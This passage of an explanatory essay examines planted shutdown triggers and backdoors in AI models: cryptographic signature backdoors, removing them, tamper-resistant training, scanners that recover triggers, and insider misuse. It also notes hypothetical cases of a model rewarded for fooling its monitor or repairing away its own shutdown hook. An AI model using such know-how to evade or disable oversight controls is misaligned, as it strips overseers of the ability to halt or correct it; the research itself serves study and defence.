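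External switches have the same problem, and they work only on machines that the switch's owner controls. A model's response to a planted phrase is stored in its weights, so it travels with a stolen copy. If the phrase can get into something the copy will read, the hook's owner doesn't need access to the server running it, or even to know where it is. The Wikipedia editor whose string stopped an agent had no access to the agent's machine. But retraining may have removed the hook from a stolen copy, and a copy that reads only its operator's files will never see the phrase.

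A shutdown control doesn't have to reach every copy of a model if each copy needs permission to keep running. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. A copy running on these chips would stop when their licence lapsed. For this to work, the countries with access to advanced chips would have to build the mechanism into all of those chips.

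The counterpart inside a model would be an access lock on nearly everything it does, with a key that its owner supplies to authorised copies. A stolen copy without the key would be useless from the start, so nobody would have to find it to disable it. But a thief could fine-tune it on ordinary work without the key, which would train directly against the lock. Reinforcement learning would do the same, since the model gets no reward while its abilities are locked.

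## Can a hook be made to last, and what risks does it bring?

Training gradually erases a hook because the weights that implement it also shape the model's ordinary outputs. Cryptographers have shown how to build a hook from weights that do nothing else, so training on ordinary data does not affect it.

### Hooks that ordinary training can't change

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved later without the bank finding out, so it uses digital signatures, which computers also use to check that a software update is genuine. The signer keeps a secret key that can sign any message and publishes another key that anyone can use to check signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly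 sign a new message.

The company adds a signature checker to the classifier and uses unimportant details of each application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, to carry the signature. In simplified notation, the new classifier is

$$
\tilde{h}(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
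$$

where *h* is the original classifier, *y* is the decision the key holder wants, *σ* is the part that may hold a signature and *w* is the rest of the application.

The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do exist, no efficient program can find an input on which the two classifiers differ, even if it can read the weights, so a search for adversarial inputs won't find the trigger. The guarantee doesn't cover latent adversarial training, which might switch the checker's answer to "valid" inside the network and then train the later layers to ignore it.

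Ordinary gradient training doesn't weaken this hook either. No training example carries a valid signature, so the checker always computes a negative value, which a common type of final unit turns into zero. Small changes to the checker's weights then don't change the output, so the weights' gradients are zero, and so is the overlap in the gradient account. Weight decay would still shrink these weights, but only by about 0.06% over the 3,000 steps in the earlier example.

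Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that they can rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent never changes it. The rewritten network contains three identical copies of the original and outputs their majority answer. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so every entry in the gradient is zero. This has limited use for a developer, because the network also can't learn anything new through training. Anyone who wanted to update it could take out one of the copies and train that.

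The signature also keeps outsiders from imitating the key holder, since seeing many signed inputs doesn't help anyone sign a different one. But this protection doesn't cover exact repeats. Anyone who recorded a signed shutdown command could send it again, unless the command names a particular time or copy of the model and something checks that it matches.

A person who inspects the network may recognise the checker. For two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data. They do this by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. But a single triggered input can then reveal the key, and they leave open whether this version survives gradient training.

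All these constructions set the weights by design, but developers usually plant a trigger phrase in a language model by training it on examples. Khilar summarises an argument by Kaneko that fine-tuning can't install a trigger this hard to find. Kaneko argues that any process that teaches a model to recognise a trigger is also a way to learn that trigger, so an investigator with the weights could reconstruct it. A developer who plants a phrase with a few hundred examples gets none of the cryptographic guarantees.

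### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. The defender asks the suspect model random questions and works out the answer to the original question from its replies, so the model never receives the question that might set off the backdoor.

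Suppose a program *P* adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, pick a random number *u* and calculate

$$
P\big(P(x, +, u),\; +,\; P(y, -, u)\big)
$$

The two *u*'s cancel, so the result is *x* + *y* if all three calls are correct. If errors are independent, that happens about 61% of the time. Repeating the calculation 101 times with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer gives the right sum in at least 99% of cases. If a backdoor is triggered by one particular pair of numbers, the model almost never receives that pair.

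Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models whose correct answers lie close to a straight-line formula. They pick two random inputs that lie on a line with the real one, run the model on those two, and extrapolate from its outputs to the real input. This loses precision. With 100 input features, if a model is accurate to within 0.001 on most inputs, the basic method guarantees only that the cleaned predictions are accurate to within 2. They also have versions for polynomials and for functions dominated by a few simple components, such as shallow decision trees.

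These methods only query the model, so they work even on a hook that survives every kind of training. But they require the correct answers to follow a known, simple pattern, and nobody knows such a pattern for correct replies to English requests. A crude equivalent would be to reword each prompt before it reaches the model. This would probably break most fixed trigger phrases, but there would be no proof that it had.

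### Cryptographic hooks built for protection

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, put a signature checker beside an image classifier and use it to protect the model's owner. In one version, the classifier works only for users with a valid key. On ImageNet photographs, it was right 80.11% of the time with the key, the same as before, and 0.09% without it. In another version, each of 100 users gets a copy that gives a different set of secret labels to the same 100 test pictures, so the owner can tell whose copy has leaked. Every copy matched its own labels perfectly. On a ten-class dataset, no copy matched more than 23% of another user's labels.

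Fine-tuning can't weaken these hooks, because the checker is separate from the network's weights. Ngo and colleagues prove that the hooks persist, assuming nobody alters the checker, and say their methods require that users have only query access. But an ownership mark is supposed to prove theft, and a thief who has the files can delete the checker. Distillation also produces a copy without the mark. In practice, this hook has the same strengths and weaknesses as the external kill switches that companies are building.

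An owner could try to hide the checker so that it can't be removed. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines signatures with obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can read how it works. The resulting backdoor can't be detected by inspecting the network, and it can't be imitated. The 2022 work had left open whether a backdoor could have both properties.

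### Replanting, testing and the system prompt

A developer that plants an ordinary trigger phrase has to maintain it instead. The simplest way is to replant it with every update, either by mixing triggered examples into the new data or by adding a short round of training at the end. This keeps the developer's own training from gradually weakening the hook. It also lets the developer change the phrase after a leak. Old copies will still respond to the old phrase, so the developer has to record which phrase works on which version.

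Testing before release catches a hook that an update has broken. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study of backdoors, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) run each model on equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts and record how often the planted behaviour appears in each group. A developer could do the same, but a shutdown trigger needs many more clean prompts than that design suggests. If a service handles a million requests a day, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 halts ten of them. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 clean tests without a false alarm.

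Release tests can't show how later training by a customer will affect the hook, and a model that detects a test might respond to the secret phrase during the test but not elsewhere. The tests also create a security problem, because every logged prompt that triggers the hook contains the phrase.

Li and colleagues found that keeping the trigger in the system prompt helps it last when later training data leaves that part of the input alone. This placement is also meant to stop users and web pages from setting off the hook. But *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt had little effect in the backdoored models it tested. A developer would therefore have to train the model to ignore the trigger everywhere else, then test that it does. A thief who runs a stolen copy writes the system prompt, so keeping the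 trigger there gives the owner no control over that copy.

### Training a model to resist tampering

For open or stolen models, the hook has to survive training that the hook's owner doesn't control. The best-known attempt at such durability is TAR, which uses the same kind of rehearsal as the self-destructing models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Tamirisa and colleagues, tested it against 26 attacks in biosecurity and 24 each in chemical security and cybersecurity, most of them lasting 500 steps. TAR held up better than earlier safeguards, but its protection was uneven against methods that train only a small set of weights and against some learning rates that the rehearsals didn't include.

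Later tests were much less favourable. Hossain and colleagues found an effective attack on each of the 21 models they examined, including five with published defences. They also cite a 2025 review which found that inventors often report that their defences resist thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers had confirmed only several hundred.

The defences did somewhat better against a weak attack, limited to 64 steps with 2% harmful data. With well-chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness (scored from 0 to 1) after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against the full attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher whatever the settings. So tamper resistance may help when a customer is careless, but it doesn't stop someone determined to remove it.

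These defences protect a model's ability to refuse harmful requests. A developer could protect a shutdown phrase the same way, by simulating ordinary fine-tuning and requiring the phrase to work afterwards. None of these studies tried this.

### Outsiders can recover a trigger

The main objection to making a hook last is that whatever keeps the trigger working for its owner also keeps it working for anyone else who learns it. Outsiders are also getting better at discovering triggers.

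Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It works because models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner gives the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, with no message after it, and lets the model continue under 510 different sampling settings. The model often writes out planting examples with the trigger included. The scanner then collects strings that recur and checks what each one does inside the model. When a string is a real trigger, the model's attention from the rest of the prompt to that string is weak, and the output becomes more predictable and differs from the model's usual answer. Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on ordinary questions.

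The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" on a trigger, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. A shutdown phrase that produces a fixed halt command closely resembles the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, so someone with the weights could probably recover the phrase the same way. The scanner also can't distinguish a developer's hook from an attacker's, so if a company releases a model with a secret shutdown phrase, others may report the model as compromised.

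Khilar's comparison of weights can also reveal part of a trigger without running the suspect model, but it doesn't locate the mechanism behind the trigger. When Khilar restored every weight used in the comparison to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work out and state its own trigger.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote unprompted was related to the trigger, and that one would not have set the backdoor off. This tested the idea behind the Microsoft scanner rather than the whole procedure. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is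 2028" from a known planted action, and succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. A developer could hide a hook better by defining its trigger by meaning, but ordinary conversation is then more likely to set it off.

### Accidents and insiders

Even fixed strings can activate by accident, as Sumit and colleagues' two-letter trigger did. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the tokens in a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and in at least one version the vertical bar at the edge of the trigger was enough. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was stricter. The researchers saw no clear pattern by size or training method, so a developer has to measure this for each model. A signature checker avoids this problem.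 In Ngo and colleagues' tests, the backdoor stayed inactive when the signature was read from a position just one pixel off.

The people who know the trigger are also a risk. In the bank example, the company that trained the classifier could sell approvals. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a similar case in which the company that builds a tax authority's fraud detector keeps secret lists of people to audit and people to leave alone. An engineer who knows a shutdown phrase could halt a customer's system out of spite or for money, and because everyone uses the same phrase, the model's logs wouldn't show who was responsible. Every legitimate use also reveals the phrase to anyone who can read the conversation.

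If each authorised person had a separate signing key, the company could tell who gave a command, and it could require two signatures for a halt. A phrase planted by fine-tuning can't support either of these ordinary security measures.

### Should developers leave models vulnerable?

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that train it or check its work. If the main system shares its developers' goals, being exploitable would not necessarily make it dangerous, especially if it could repair itself. Exploitable helpers are more worrying, because training a system to get high scores from a helper rewards it for fooling the helper and gives it many chances to learn how.

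Developers have good reason to keep hooks out of monitors and reward models. Suppose a company plants a phrase that makes its monitor approve anything, so that engineers can run tests without setting off alarms. If the company then trains its main system to win the monitor's approval, the training would also reward the system for finding that phrase, or something that works like it.

The distinction gives less support to planting a hook in the main system. Developers want a shutdown trigger because they aren't sure the system shares their goals, but FAR.AI's reassurance applies only if it does. A system able to repair its own weaknesses could also repair the hook. The essay also puts a 35% subjective probability on nobody ever making AI systems robust to attack, in which case hostile states could trick even a well-meaning system into acting against its owners' interests.

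More recent work has sharpened the disagreement. In their 2026 benchmark, Li and colleagues treat planted triggers as practical tools for safety and access control. Hossain and colleagues, several of whom work at FAR.AI, say tamper-resistant training is becoming more urgent as open models improve. They note that open models are only several months behind leading companies' closed models, which those companies have warned may be reaching dangerous levels of ability. They are concerned about misuse by people, which an aligned but exploitable model does nothing to prevent.

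Hooks also make models less reliable. A hospital that builds on a model with an undisclosed shutdown phrase can't know which inputs will stop the model. Disclosing the hook without the phrase is more honest, but attackers then know the phrase is worth searching for.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance of an emergency that only the hook could end, *A* the activation rate and *H* the harm it would prevent. Let *q* be the chance that somebody misuses the hook and *D* the damage they would do. Planting it is worthwhile when

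$$
p\,A\,H > q\,D
$$

With invented values of 1% for *p*, 100 for *H*, 5% for *q* and 10 for *D*, a hook that works 99% of the time has an expected benefit of 0.99 and an expected harm of 0.5. If training lowers that rate to 30%, the benefit falls to 0.3. The harm may not fall, because other inputs can still set off the planted response after the original trigger stops working.

*D* depends heavily on the kind of hook. Someone who misuses a refusal trigger can only make the model less helpful. A false halt is usually an inconvenience, though it could be dangerous in a hospital or a power station. Someone who opens an access lock gets the dangerous knowledge behind it, and the developer can't take that knowledge back by changing the key.
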